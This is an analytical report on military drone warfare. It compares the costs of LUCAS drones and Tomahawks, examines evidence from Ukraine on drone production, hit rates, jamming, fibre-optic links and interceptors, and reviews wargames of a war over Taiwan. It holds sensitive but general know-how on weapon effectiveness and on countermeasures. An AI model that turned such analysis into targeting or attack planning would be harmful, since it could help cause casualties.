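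West's office says cheap systems like these are replacing munitions that cost millions of dollars. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which has a warhead of about 450 kilograms, costs $2 million to $2.5 million, according to Altman. At the middle of that range, $2.25 million, one Tomahawk costs as much as 64 LUCAS drones.

LUCAS offers far more separate attacks for the money, but its advantage in warhead weight is much smaller. The 64 drones carry about 1,150 kilograms of warheads in total, roughly 2.6 times as much as the missile.

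CENTCOM has not said what share of its LUCAS drones reach their targets, so this calculation of the cost per target destroyed uses two assumptions:

- **10% arrive.** Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, told Newdick that about one in ten attack drones in Ukraine hit their targets without his company's software.
- **50% arrive.** This is a guess at what might happen against weak or badly damaged defences.

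Suppose 90% of Tomahawks arrive in both cases, which favours the missile if the defences are good. A soft target, such as a parked aircraft or a radar, needs one hit from either weapon. The hardened target is a reinforced concrete command post that one Tomahawk can destroy. Twenty-five LUCAS warheads would match the weight of the missile's warhead, but they may still not do the same damage.

| Weapon and arrival rate | Soft target | Hardened target, if small hits add up | Hardened target, if they do not |
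|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS, 10% | $350,000 | $8.75 million | Cannot destroy it |
| LUCAS, 50% | $70,000 | $1.75 million | Cannot destroy it |
| Tomahawk, 90% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Against soft targets, LUCAS is 7 times cheaper than the missile at the low arrival rate and about 36 times cheaper at the high one. It would remain cheaper unless fewer than 1.4% of the drones arrived, or 2.4% if every drone needed a $25,000 satellite connection. At the low rate, a commander would need 22 drones for a 90% chance of destroying a particular radar. They would cost $770,000, about a third of the price of one missile, assuming that whatever stops one drone does not also stop the rest.

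The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so a warhead 25 times heavier reaches only about three times as far. Many small warheads therefore work better against fragile, spread-out targets, such as aircraft parked along a runway. But a weapon has to deliver enough force at one point to break through a hardened target's thick concrete roof. Twenty-five drones hitting different parts of the roof over several minutes would probably only scar it.

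In that case the probability of success is close to zero, so a lower price does not help. If the damage from small hits accumulated, LUCAS would be cheaper only when more than 35% of the drones reached the target. Some bunkers are also too deep for a Tomahawk and require a heavy bomb dropped from an aircraft.

Hardened sites often have vulnerable parts, though. A LUCAS that cannot penetrate a command post may still disable it for a while by destroying the antennas or generators outside. The missile is much faster, which gives it an advantage against targets likely to move. An operator with a satellite link could redirect the drone to a launcher that has driven away, but only if someone has tracked the launcher.

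Arrival rates also explain why the Pentagon is interested in Shield AI's Hivemind software. Tseng says that ten out of ten drones using it hit their targets in Ukraine. This is a sales claim, and LUCAS would mostly face different targets and defences. But the software would be worth buying even with a much lower hit rate. Tseng described a small drone that costs $8,000, including about $1,000 for the software. If one in ten of these drones hits its target without the software, the software pays for itself once the hit rate reaches about 11.5%.

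### More factories, and the effect on missile stocks

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Pentagon planned to mass-produce LUCAS. Militarnyi reported that engineers were still refining the design at that point. Funding was also less settled than for small drones. At the March 5 hearing, Wicker asked where the Pentagon would find the funds for larger drones, and West replied that his effort was "singularly focused" on Group 1.

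LUCAS production should be easier to expand than that of most American weapons because the government owns the airframe design and can give it to other manufacturers. Colonel Nicholas Law, who directs experimentation in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, said at Yuma that the drone was "designed to go to multiple manufacturers". The Army compared the idea to the Liberty ships of the Second World War, simple cargo vessels that many shipyards built to one plan.

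Machina Labs, a Californian robotics company, is another supplier. It received a $9 million contract to show that robots can build LUCAS drones at remote sites, in factories that fit inside shipping containers, according to Altman (2026) in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*. The company must first develop a metal airframe and prove that it is good enough, Singsit (2026) reports in *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*. The contract is for testing the production method, not for supplying large numbers of drones.

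Making airframes near the fighting would save cargo space, because flat sheet metal takes up less room than finished drones. Engines, electronics and warheads would still have to come from elsewhere. If any of those are scarce, a container factory would produce airframes faster without increasing the number of finished drones.

Demand is likely to grow. In August CENTCOM announced Task Force Falcon Strike, which will operate one-way attack drones with partner countries (Seapower Magazine, *CENTCOM Launches First-Ever Multinational Attack Drone Task Force*, 2026). The Army is considering using long-range attack drones against warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe, according to Trevithick and Altman's *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (2026). An 18-kilogram warhead could wreck a ship's radar or a missile on its launcher, but is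 very unlikely to sink a large warship.

Hegseth said on March 5 that there was "no shortage of munitions", although Altman reported continuing concern about the stockpile. LUCAS can hardly have done much to preserve America's missiles in the first weeks of the war. If 10% to 50% reached their targets, 50 drones would destroy 5 to 25 soft targets and save at most about 28 Tomahawks. At the same rates, the 1,300 drones delivered by November could save at most about 140 to 720. These are upper limits because aircraft could have hit many of the same targets with guided bombs that cost much less than a Tomahawk.

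LUCAS also cannot replace the interceptors that defend American bases and Gulf cities, and those interceptors were a large part of the concern about stocks. Altman noted that Iran still had thousands of missiles and drones after six days of bombing. Cooper said the military used to fire $2 million missiles at $50,000 drones and was now often shooting down $100,000 drones with $10,000 weapons. He did not name the weapons or say how often they worked. If he is roughly right, the 24,000 counter-drone systems have probably done more to save expensive missiles than the 1,300 attack drones.

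## The war in Ukraine: evidence from drones used by the million

The United States has used LUCAS drones in one war, in small numbers and alongside the world's strongest air force. Russia and Ukraine use attack drones by the million, and each has spent years learning to stop the other's. Their war provides the best available evidence of what drones would achieve in the numbers Hegseth wants. Most of that evidence comes from governments, companies and charities with reasons to exaggerate, so it helps to check the figures against one another.

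### How many drones each side makes

Ukrainian officials put their country's output at roughly 4 million drones of all kinds in 2025. By July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put it at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). Travis Metz's figure of 500,000 small attack drones a month equals 6 million a year, so 6 to 9 million a year seems a reasonable range.

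Orders have run ahead of deliveries in Ukraine too. The defence ministry announced on October 11 that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 but had received only about 3.7 times as many. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) covers the announcement, but its headline mistakenly describes deliveries to one agency as national production. Ukrainian units and charities also buy drones, so the agency's purchases could grow faster than the factories' output.

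Most of the public numbers for Russia are plans that its opponents say they have discovered. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia intends to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than in 2025, along with 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. *20 миллионов дронов* (Билык, 2026) reports that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, says Russia plans to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027. Russia may miss these targets, as the Pentagon has missed some of its own.

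### The share of casualties

Senator Reed told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that more than half of battlefield casualties in Ukraine are now attributed to drones, but he did not explain how the figure was calculated. In January 2026, Zelensky said that drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets Ukraine destroyed.

The Ukrainian figure is based largely on video. Drone units upload recordings of their hits, officials check them, and the units earn points they can exchange for equipment. In 2025 Ukraine recorded nearly 820,000 hits this way.

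Counting losses from video overstates the share caused by drones. Almost every drone attack is recorded, whereas a shell that lands among trees may kill soldiers without being filmed. Several drones may hit the same vehicle, often after a mine has already stopped it, and units that earn points for hits have an incentive to claim each one. Hospital records avoid some of these problems, but they omit soldiers who die before reaching a hospital, and surgeons cannot always tell fragments of a drone's warhead from those of a mortar bomb.

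A share above half is still plausible. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, regularly do fieldwork with Ukrainian units. Their paper *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) estimates that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

But a high share can also mean that an army is short of other weapons. If drones cause 700 casualties in a month and all other weapons cause 300, the drones' share is 70%. If the army then gets enough shells to raise the other weapons' total to 900, the drones' share falls to 44%, even though drones still cause 700. So the Pentagon can't infer from the share in Ukraine what share of casualties drones would cause in an American war.

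### How often a small drone hits

Watling and Reynolds found that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Jakub Jajcay served in a drone team on the Ukrainian side. In his 2025 War on the Rocks article, *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, he reported that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to turn down because of weather, jamming or faulty equipment.

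The national totals suggest something similar, with 820,000 recorded hits for about 4 million drones, or about one hit for every five drones. This is a rough check because the 4 million includes reconnaissance drones and drones still in storage, and because one reusable bomber can score many hits.

When drones cost $500 each and 20% to 40% of them hit their targets, each hit costs $1,250 to $2,500. With the Pentagon's $5,000 drones, each hit would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the same rates.

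Watling and Reynolds write that FPV drones are good at wounding infantry, but that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle fail to destroy it. If 30% of drones hit a tank and 30% of those hits destroy it, an army needs about 11 drones per tank destroyed. Those drones would cost roughly $5,600 at the Ukrainian price or $56,000 at the American one, far less than the tank, which is worth millions.

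### What stops small drones

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or the drone's video. The drone is most vulnerable in the last seconds of flight, because it drops behind trees or hills and loses signal just as it gets close to a jammer on the target. When pilots switch to other frequencies, the enemy adjusts its jammers, which is one reason for the two-week redesigns that Senator Shaheen described.

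A drone controlled through an optical fibre avoids this problem, even inside a building or close to the ground. But it has to carry the spool, which weighs about a kilogram or more for 10 kilometres of fibre. The extra weight slows the drone and reduces the warhead it can carry, and the fibre can snag or break.

Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi said in November that Russia was using "tens of thousands" of fibre-optic drones (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). If he meant 50,000 a month, that would be only about 8% of the FPV drones Russia plans to make. There are no good public measurements of how much fibre raises the hit rate. Comparing hit rates would be difficult anyway, because commanders tend to reserve fibre-optic drones for better pilots and the places with the most jamming.

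The other response is AI guidance for the final approach, in which software tracks the shape of the pilot's chosen target from one camera frame to the next. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, which meant one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine.

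If those rates are right, the software is a bargain. A $500 drone that hits 15% of the time costs about $3,300 per hit. At 75%, the army could pay up to $2,000 more per drone without raising the cost per hit. But Bondar's starting rate is lower than the rates found by Jajcay and by Watling and Reynolds, so part of the gain may come from using a baseline measured in bad conditions. Nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software. It also has trouble with smoke, camouflage and targets that look like their surroundings.

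AI guidance has not been common enough to explain the course of the war so far. Adam Ropelewski, in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), cites a July 2025 announcement that the company Auterion would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits, enough for less than 1% of a year's drone production. Other companies sell similar software, but pilots flew most of the drones in 2025 by hand all the way to the target.

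Fibre and software do little to help drones in bad weather. Fog hides the target from the camera, strong wind pushes a light quadcopter off course, and cold drains its battery. Russian infantry have used foggy days to move through areas where drones would normally catch them. Artillery crews can keep firing at known positions in the same conditions.

Physical barriers have also become more important as jamming has become less reliable. Both armies hang nets over supply roads because a propeller that touches a net usually tangles. Nets are cheap and work equally well against drones guided by radio, fibre-optic cable or AI, though pilots look for gaps and shellfire tears holes. Soldiers also carry shotguns, and crews fly interceptor drones into enemy drones. Interceptors work best against reconnaissance drones and bombers, which stay in the air long enough for crews to find them, whereas an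 FPV drone may reach its target within a few minutes.

### Russia's long-range campaign

Russia builds its own versions of the Shahed, called Geran, and launches them at Ukrainian cities, power stations, ports and railways, usually at night. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted about 56,700 air attacks in 2025, 96% of them by drone, or roughly 54,000 drones. The share of drones that Ukraine failed to stop rose from 2% in February to 20% in October.

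A large part of the 2025 total was decoys. A decoy such as the Gerbera looks like an attack drone on radar but is smaller and cheaper, and usually carries little or no explosive. It makes defenders waste ammunition and attention. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung estimates that decoys made up about 40% of the drones Russia launched in October 2025. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, finds almost the same share two months later, when 3,065 of the 5,131 drones were attack drones.

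During 2026 Russia replaced many of the decoys and slower drones with jet-powered Gerans, which fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) compiles the Ukrainian air force's daily reports and concludes that very few of the drones in November were decoys. Myronyshena reports Zelensky's figures for September.

| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Decoys |
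|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 5,300 | 80% | About 40% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | No figure | 40% |
| September 2026 | More than 2,730 jets, plus others | About 55% of the jets | No figure |
| October 2026 | About 5,980 | No figure | No figure |
| November 2026 | 6,421, including 2,809 jets | 82%, including 73% of the jets | Very few |

The attacks became more dangerous between October 2025 and November 2026, even though the overall interception rate improved slightly. In October 2025 about 1,060 drones got through. If the defenders stopped decoys and attack drones equally often, about 640 of those carried warheads. In November 2026 the total was 1,137, and nearly all of them were probably armed. On these estimates, the number of armed drones that got through rose by almost 80%.

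About four in five of the drones that Ukraine failed to intercept in March and April 2026 hit a target, if drones caused all the hits. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counts 671 such drones and 515 targets hit in March, and 722 drones and 595 targets hit in April.

This allows a rough estimate of Russia's cost per hit. If four in five of the 1,137 drones that got through in November hit their targets, that makes about 910 hits. Russia does not publish prices, but if the 6,421 drones cost an average of $50,000, it spent $321 million, or about $350,000 per hit. Jet-powered drones cost more than the basic model, and at an average of $100,000 the cost per hit would be about $700,000. In both cases, a hit costs about seven times the average price of a drone.

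Using drones is also not obviously cheaper than using missiles. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung writes that cruise and ballistic missiles have up to ten times the destructive power of a drone. The drones needed for ten hits would cost $3.5 million. If those hits did the same damage as one missile hit, a missile that cost less than that per hit would be the better choice. Russia seems to want both weapons. It fired an average of 184 cruise and ballistic missiles a month in the first five months of 2026, up from 109 a year earlier.

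But drones also help in these attacks by forcing the defenders to spread out and fire, which makes it easier for the missiles to get through. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones in 2026, and calls this a systematic bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). Zelensky says that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*), about eleven times the whole budget of the Drone Dominance Program.

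### Interceptors that cost less than their targets

Early in the war, defenders often had to choose between expensive missiles and machine guns that could cover only a small area. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, 80 times as much as a $50,000 drone it might be fired at, and factories cannot make nearly enough Patriots.

Ukraine's answer was a small, fast drone that a pilot flies into the attacker. Powers reports that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, buys these interceptors for under $2,000 each. If one in four hits, each kill costs $8,000 and the attacker loses about $6 for every $1 the defender spends. The defender spends more than the attacker loses only if a kill takes more than 25 interceptors. Radars, crews and missed attacks add to the real cost, but the margin leaves a lot of room for them.

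*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine developed these interceptors while Russia moved to jet-powered drones. A basic Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, while a jet-powered drone at 650 kilometres an hour takes nine. Many interceptors that can catch a basic Shahed from behind are too slow to catch a jet-powered one, so the crew has to be in the right place in advance.

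Shooting down one jet-powered Geran costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to figures from the volunteer Serhii Sternenko's foundation cited in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026). The foundation raises money for drones, so it has an interest in the comparison. NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) reports that Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, thinks Ukraine can design interceptors fast enough for the jets but will struggle to make them cheaply in large numbers.

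So far Ukraine has adapted faster than this suggests. It stopped about 55% of jet drones in September and 73% in November. In one week at the end of November, it stopped 77% of jet drones and 91% of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). 255 jet drones still got through that week, compared with about 70 other drones.

Koretskyi had also warned that Russia might launch 6,500 jets in November, but Owl Insight counted fewer than half that number. The real monthly total may be higher than its count, because Owl Insight focuses on night-time attacks and Vivdych's figures imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets in a single week.

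The improvement in drone interception depends partly on equipment that Ukraine does not control. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) identifies interruptions to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, as a threat to further progress. LUCAS also relies on SpaceX's satellites.

### Has cheap precision changed war?

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on Replicator, calls the change "precise mass". In *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, he argues that armies used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, but that cheap sensors, commercial manufacturing and AI now let them have both numbers and accuracy. He still sees a role for expensive weapons, but thinks a military that relies on them alone will run out of them.

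Infantry tactics are good evidence for his view, because armies stop attacking in large groups only when those groups have become too easy to kill. Firsov says that Russian assault groups once had 30 to 50 soldiers and now have two to four. Commanders watch the front continuously through reconnaissance drones, and an FPV drone can chase almost anyone they see.

Ukraine's attacks inside Russia also support him. In November 2026 they affected about 60% of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026). Russia did not necessarily lose 60% of its fuel, because a refinery with one damaged unit can often keep working. But Ukraine has few long-range missiles and no bombers that could reach those refineries, so it could hardly have attacked them without cheap drones.

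Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in 2026, including 15,800 in November, as Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reports. The claim is probably too high. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) put Ukrainian production of long-range drones at about 300 a day in August, or 9,000 a month. Production may have grown since, and Russia may be counting decoys and shorter-range drones, but Owl Insight thinks the ministry heavily manipulates its figures.

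Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that new weapons have transformed war. He argued in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, that the results in Ukraine depended mainly on how well each army used its forces. Ukraine broke through quickly near Kharkiv in 2022, where Russian defences were thin, but failed in the south in 2023, where they were deep and well prepared. The two sides had much the same technology in both battles. Tanks also remained useful despite heavy losses in the Second World War, when Germany lost more of them in 1943 than it had at the start of that year.

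Biddle wrote that article before either army had FPV drones by the million, which weakens it as evidence about 2026. His explanation can still account for much of what has happened since. For more than a century, soldiers have responded to deadlier weapons by spreading out, hiding and digging in, and a four-man assault group is an extreme version of that.

Jajcay, another sceptic, writes that most of his team's successful drone attacks hit targets that another weapon had already struck, and that only a small percentage of sorties did something a cheaper weapon, such as a mortar, could not have done. Ukraine turned to FPV drones on a large scale in 2023 and 2024, when it was short of shells. An army with plenty of artillery and aircraft might have found less use for them.

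Russia's method of attack also supports the sceptics, because it needed glide bombs and infantry as well as drones. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, describes how Russian forces combined fibre-optic drones, Geran-2s and heavy glide bombs from aircraft to open gaps in Ukrainian positions and drone defences. Infantry then slipped through. ISW thinks the campaign likely enabled Russia's advances near Pokrovsk and Huliaipole.

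Russia's drone production, however, suggests that drones do more than make up for a shortage of artillery. Russia has had more shells than Ukraine for most of the war, and its air force drops glide bombs every day, yet it makes 7.3 million drones a year. It apparently finds that drones do things shells do not, such as following a moving vehicle or hitting the entrance of a shelter.

A sceptic can reply that Russia also has a gap, because Ukrainian air defences keep its aircraft from flying freely over the battlefield. American jets with guided bombs might destroy many of the same vehicles, as well as the drone crews. Neither army in Ukraine has been able to try this, so the war has not tested it.

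Long-range drones have also achieved less than the strongest version of "precise mass" would predict. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that reported damage in Ukraine rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026, especially near the front and around ports, industry and energy sites. It interprets this pattern as a Russian attempt to wear down Ukraine's ability to fight, repair and negotiate. The strikes have done Ukraine great harm but have not made it accept Russia's terms.

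Horowitz and Biddle are partly answering different questions. The evidence since 2023 strongly favours Horowitz on whether cheap drones have changed how soldiers move, hide and die at the front, and it favours Biddle on whether drones can win a war without artillery, aircraft and infantry. The Pentagon's policy of adding drones to its existing force fits both findings. The war in Ukraine has not produced the evidence needed to justify replacing that force with drones.

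### What carries over to American forces

The need for protection against drones is the lesson from Ukraine that most clearly applies to the United States. Enemy drones would attack American troops no matter how many shells and aircraft the United States had. An air force can bomb factories and launch sites, but it cannot easily find every infantryman with a quadcopter in a bag. Ukraine's experience with interceptors is also useful because it involves the same Shahed designs that Iran has fired at American bases.

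American crews would probably also have low hit rates, because they would face jamming, bad weather and broken parts, and they have less experience than Ukrainian crews. Planners who assume that one drone destroys one target will buy far too few drones.

Ukraine's rate of drone use is harder to apply to American forces. If Ukraine uses 6 to 9 million FPV drones a year along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, that is 14 to 20 drones per kilometre every day. An American brigade that held 10 kilometres at the same rate would need 140 to 200 a day, and the 13,440 drones that the Pentagon had received by late August would last it two to three months. But these numbers come from a front where drone crews have had years to prepare. They work from cellars a few kilometres behind the line, know the roads the enemy has to use and get new drones by van. A brigade that advanced 30 kilometres a day might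 use far fewer, because it would have to carry its drones, batteries and antennas and would have less time to fly the drones.

The static front also makes defence easier, because soldiers can hang nets over a road they use every night for a year. Doing this for a road they will use once is hardly practical, so troops on the move would have to rely more on jammers, guns and interceptors that travel with them.

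Ukraine's rapid design changes are only partly a guide for the Pentagon, because an enemy may keep its best jamming methods secret until a war begins. The frames, motors and warheads of drones bought now would probably still be useful in several years, but some of the radios and software might fail on the first day of a war. Buying drones with replaceable radios, and paying manufacturers to stay ready to supply new ones, would make a large stockpile less risky.

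## A war over Taiwan, and how units would use drones in large numbers

US planners prepare above all for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a self-governing island that Beijing claims. Ukrainian drone crews can drive to the front, but the Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometres wide, and most American bases in the region are several hundred to several thousand kilometres from it. An FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometres can't reach a Chinese ship in the strait from any of those bases.

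When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised the problem before the Senate Armed Services Committee in March, Travis Metz conceded that the distances make many of the FPV drones his programme tests unsuitable for many missions in the region. Major General Marks, whose DAWG handles larger attack drones, said the military needs ones that fly much farther than those it was then designing.

In *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a Department of Defense memo he signed on July 10, 2025, Hegseth had nevertheless told the services to give small drones to Indo-Pacific units first. Those units could use them to defend an island or an airfield, but most of the "hundreds of thousands" would be useless against an invasion fleet unless they were already on Taiwan.

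### Getting drones close enough

*Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war. Shipping them in peacetime would be easy. If each boxed drone takes up 0.03 cubic metres, 100,000 would fill about 45 forty-foot containers. Once a war began, the same delivery would tie up scarce transport and expose its crews to Chinese missiles.

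The obstacles to storing American drones on Taiwan before a war are mainly political. Beijing might treat American weapons stores there as a provocation, and CNAS warns that Washington would have to weigh this risk against the military benefit. China would probably open the war with thousands of air and missile strikes, so the drones would have to be hidden in many places. Taiwanese troops would have to fly most of them, because the United States has very few people on the island.

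Ships and aircraft could carry drones part of the way. The Navy has launched a LUCAS from a small warship, and aircraft can release some smaller drones, such as the Altius-600. But a ship launching drones with a range of 100 kilometres would have to come within 100 kilometres of a Chinese fleet whose missiles reach much farther. Risking a warship and its crew to deliver cheap weapons makes little sense, though uncrewed boats might deliver them instead.

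Drones launched from land need a much longer range. The middle of the strait is roughly 850 kilometres from Kadena, the large US air base on Okinawa, and 2,900 from Guam. LUCAS has a published range of 650 to 800 kilometres, so it could not reach that point from either. It could reach the strait from Japan's westernmost islands, about 350 kilometres away, or from the northern Philippines, if the government concerned allowed the launches.

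A long flight also gives the target time to move. At the Shahed's speed of 180 kilometres an hour, a drone takes nearly four hours to fly 700 kilometres, and a ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 110 kilometres in that time. The drone therefore needs either a satellite link, which China would try to jam, or sensors and software that can find a ship without help. Because extra range and better sensors cost money, Pettyjohn and Campbell expect American drones for this war to be more expensive and less numerous than Taiwan's (*Hellscape for Taiwan*, 2026).

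The large reusable drones the United States already owns are not a good substitute. FlightGlobal, summarising the 2024 CNAS study, notes that the military has relatively few Reapers and Global Hawks and that such aircraft are unlikely to survive in contested airspace.

### The "Hellscape" concept

Admiral Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told *The Washington Post* in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". According to Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail*, he wanted to make Chinese forces' lives "utterly miserable for a month" to gain time for other U.S. forces to arrive. Anderson (2024), in *Exploiting Offensive Use of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems (sUAS)*, also calls the concept a delaying action, which would involve Marine and Army units and aircraft carriers as well as drones.

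Much of the plan is classified. Naval News expects it to use uncrewed systems in the air, on the water and underwater, including large surveillance aircraft, so the Drone Dominance Program could supply only a small part of what the plan requires. According to Erickson (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said supporters of the idea "should prepare to burn in hell".

Pettyjohn and Campbell, both at CNAS, think the concept suits Taiwan better than the United States, because Taiwan can use cheap short-range drones from its own territory. Their version has four layers:

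| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, cruise missiles, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles | Damage ships and use up their defensive missiles |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, attack drones with a range of 50 to 100 km | Slow the landing craft, then attack them in salvos of 15 to 20 drones |
| Last 5 km | FPV drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Hit landing craft during their final ten minutes or so at sea |
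| The beach | FPV drones, bomber drones, mines, anti-tank missiles | Stop the troops from moving inland |

FPV drones appear only in the last two layers. In the outer one, Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that 100 Shahed-like drones would hit only two or three ships, and that firing 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles with them would raise the total to about ten.

At $50,000 per drone, the 100 drones cost $5 million, or about $2 million for each ship they hit, which is far less than the price of a destroyer. But China has more than 140 major surface warships, and a drone with a 50- to 100-kilogram warhead would be more likely to wreck a ship's electronics than to sink it. Even temporary damage could help Taiwan, though, because China needs its landing ships to make several crossings. China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in a single trip, according to one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell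 cite.

Taiwan recently bought 400 Harpoons, according to Wes Hutto in the Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*. That is enough for eight raids of the size Pettyjohn and Campbell describe, which would damage about 80 ships if every raid matched their estimate. China would probably destroy some of the launchers first. But later raids might do better than the first, because the ships would have used up many of their interceptors on cheap drones.

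Taiwan is far from having the drones the concept requires. It can make about 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year and wants to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Hutto doubts that it will ever build such a force. He argues that armed forces buy fighters and submarines partly to show that they belong to a real state, which matters a great deal to a government that few others recognise. Taiwan's main parties also disagree about how serious the Chinese threat is, and voters may not want the island to be heavily militarised.

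The first objection seems weaker than the second. Taiwan agreed to pay $8.1 billion for 66 new F-16s, or about $123 million each. For the price of one jet, it could buy nearly 2,500 long-range drones at $50,000 each, so it could build a large drone force while keeping most of its traditional forces. Political division is harder to fix with money. Hutto concludes that Taiwan needs a clear American commitment to its defence, with or without a Hellscape.

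### What the wargames found, and what they cannot prove

For the 2024 study, CNAS researchers examined the use of drones in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and compiled data on military drone transfers since 1995. They also ran a tabletop exercise to develop ways of using drones in a war over Taiwan. They concluded that China was better placed to benefit from drones than the United States or Taiwan, because it had a large and varied fleet and would be fighting close to home. They expected drones to complement aircraft, artillery and missiles, and urged the Pentagon to buy "good enough" drones with a longer range. Since then the Pentagon has ordered many more drones, but mostly short-range ones, so China probably still has the advantage of fighting close to home.

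China is also planning for drones in large numbers. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) reviews Chinese military writing from 2020 to 2024. It finds that the Chinese military is developing autonomous swarms and that Chinese authors discuss using drones in a landing on Taiwan or a blockade of it.

CSIS played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times in a more conventional wargame, published in January 2023 as *The First Battle of the Next War*. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of service members. CSIS ran the games before the Pentagon announced Replicator, so the defenders presumably won with far fewer drones than Hegseth wants. If the results are right, the main argument for buying the drones is that they could reduce those losses or deter the invasion.

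The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that in US Air Force wargames, swarms of fairly cheap, highly autonomous drones that share data were decisive in defending the island. CNAS describes a related 2020 RAND Corporation study in which hundreds of such drones serve mainly to find the Chinese fleet and guide long-range missiles to it. This is evidence for networked drones that can search a large area, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of one-way attack drones.

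China might blockade Taiwan instead of invading. CSIS wargamed a blockade 26 times, Mark Cancian said at its *Report Launch*. The Chinese coast guard and maritime militia could begin by boarding and seizing merchant ships bound for Taiwan. The long-range drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe would attack any ship they came across. That might be acceptable against an invasion fleet, but during a blockade it would endanger the ships bringing Taiwan food and fuel.

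A wargame can show that a plan depends on something its planners overlooked, such as a stock of missiles that runs out in the first week. But the organisers have to choose beforehand how often a drone will hit a defended ship in heavy jamming, so the game can't test that number. If they assume that 10% of drones hit and the true rate is 2%, running the game 24 times won't correct the error. Winning 20 games out of 24 also doesn't mean an 83% chance of winning the war, because the organisers pick the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from possible futures.

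No military has yet attempted a landing against a defender with large numbers of precision weapons, so there is little historical evidence to test the assumptions. Pettyjohn and Campbell also helped write both CNAS reports, so the reports are not fully independent of each other.

### Treating small drones as ammunition

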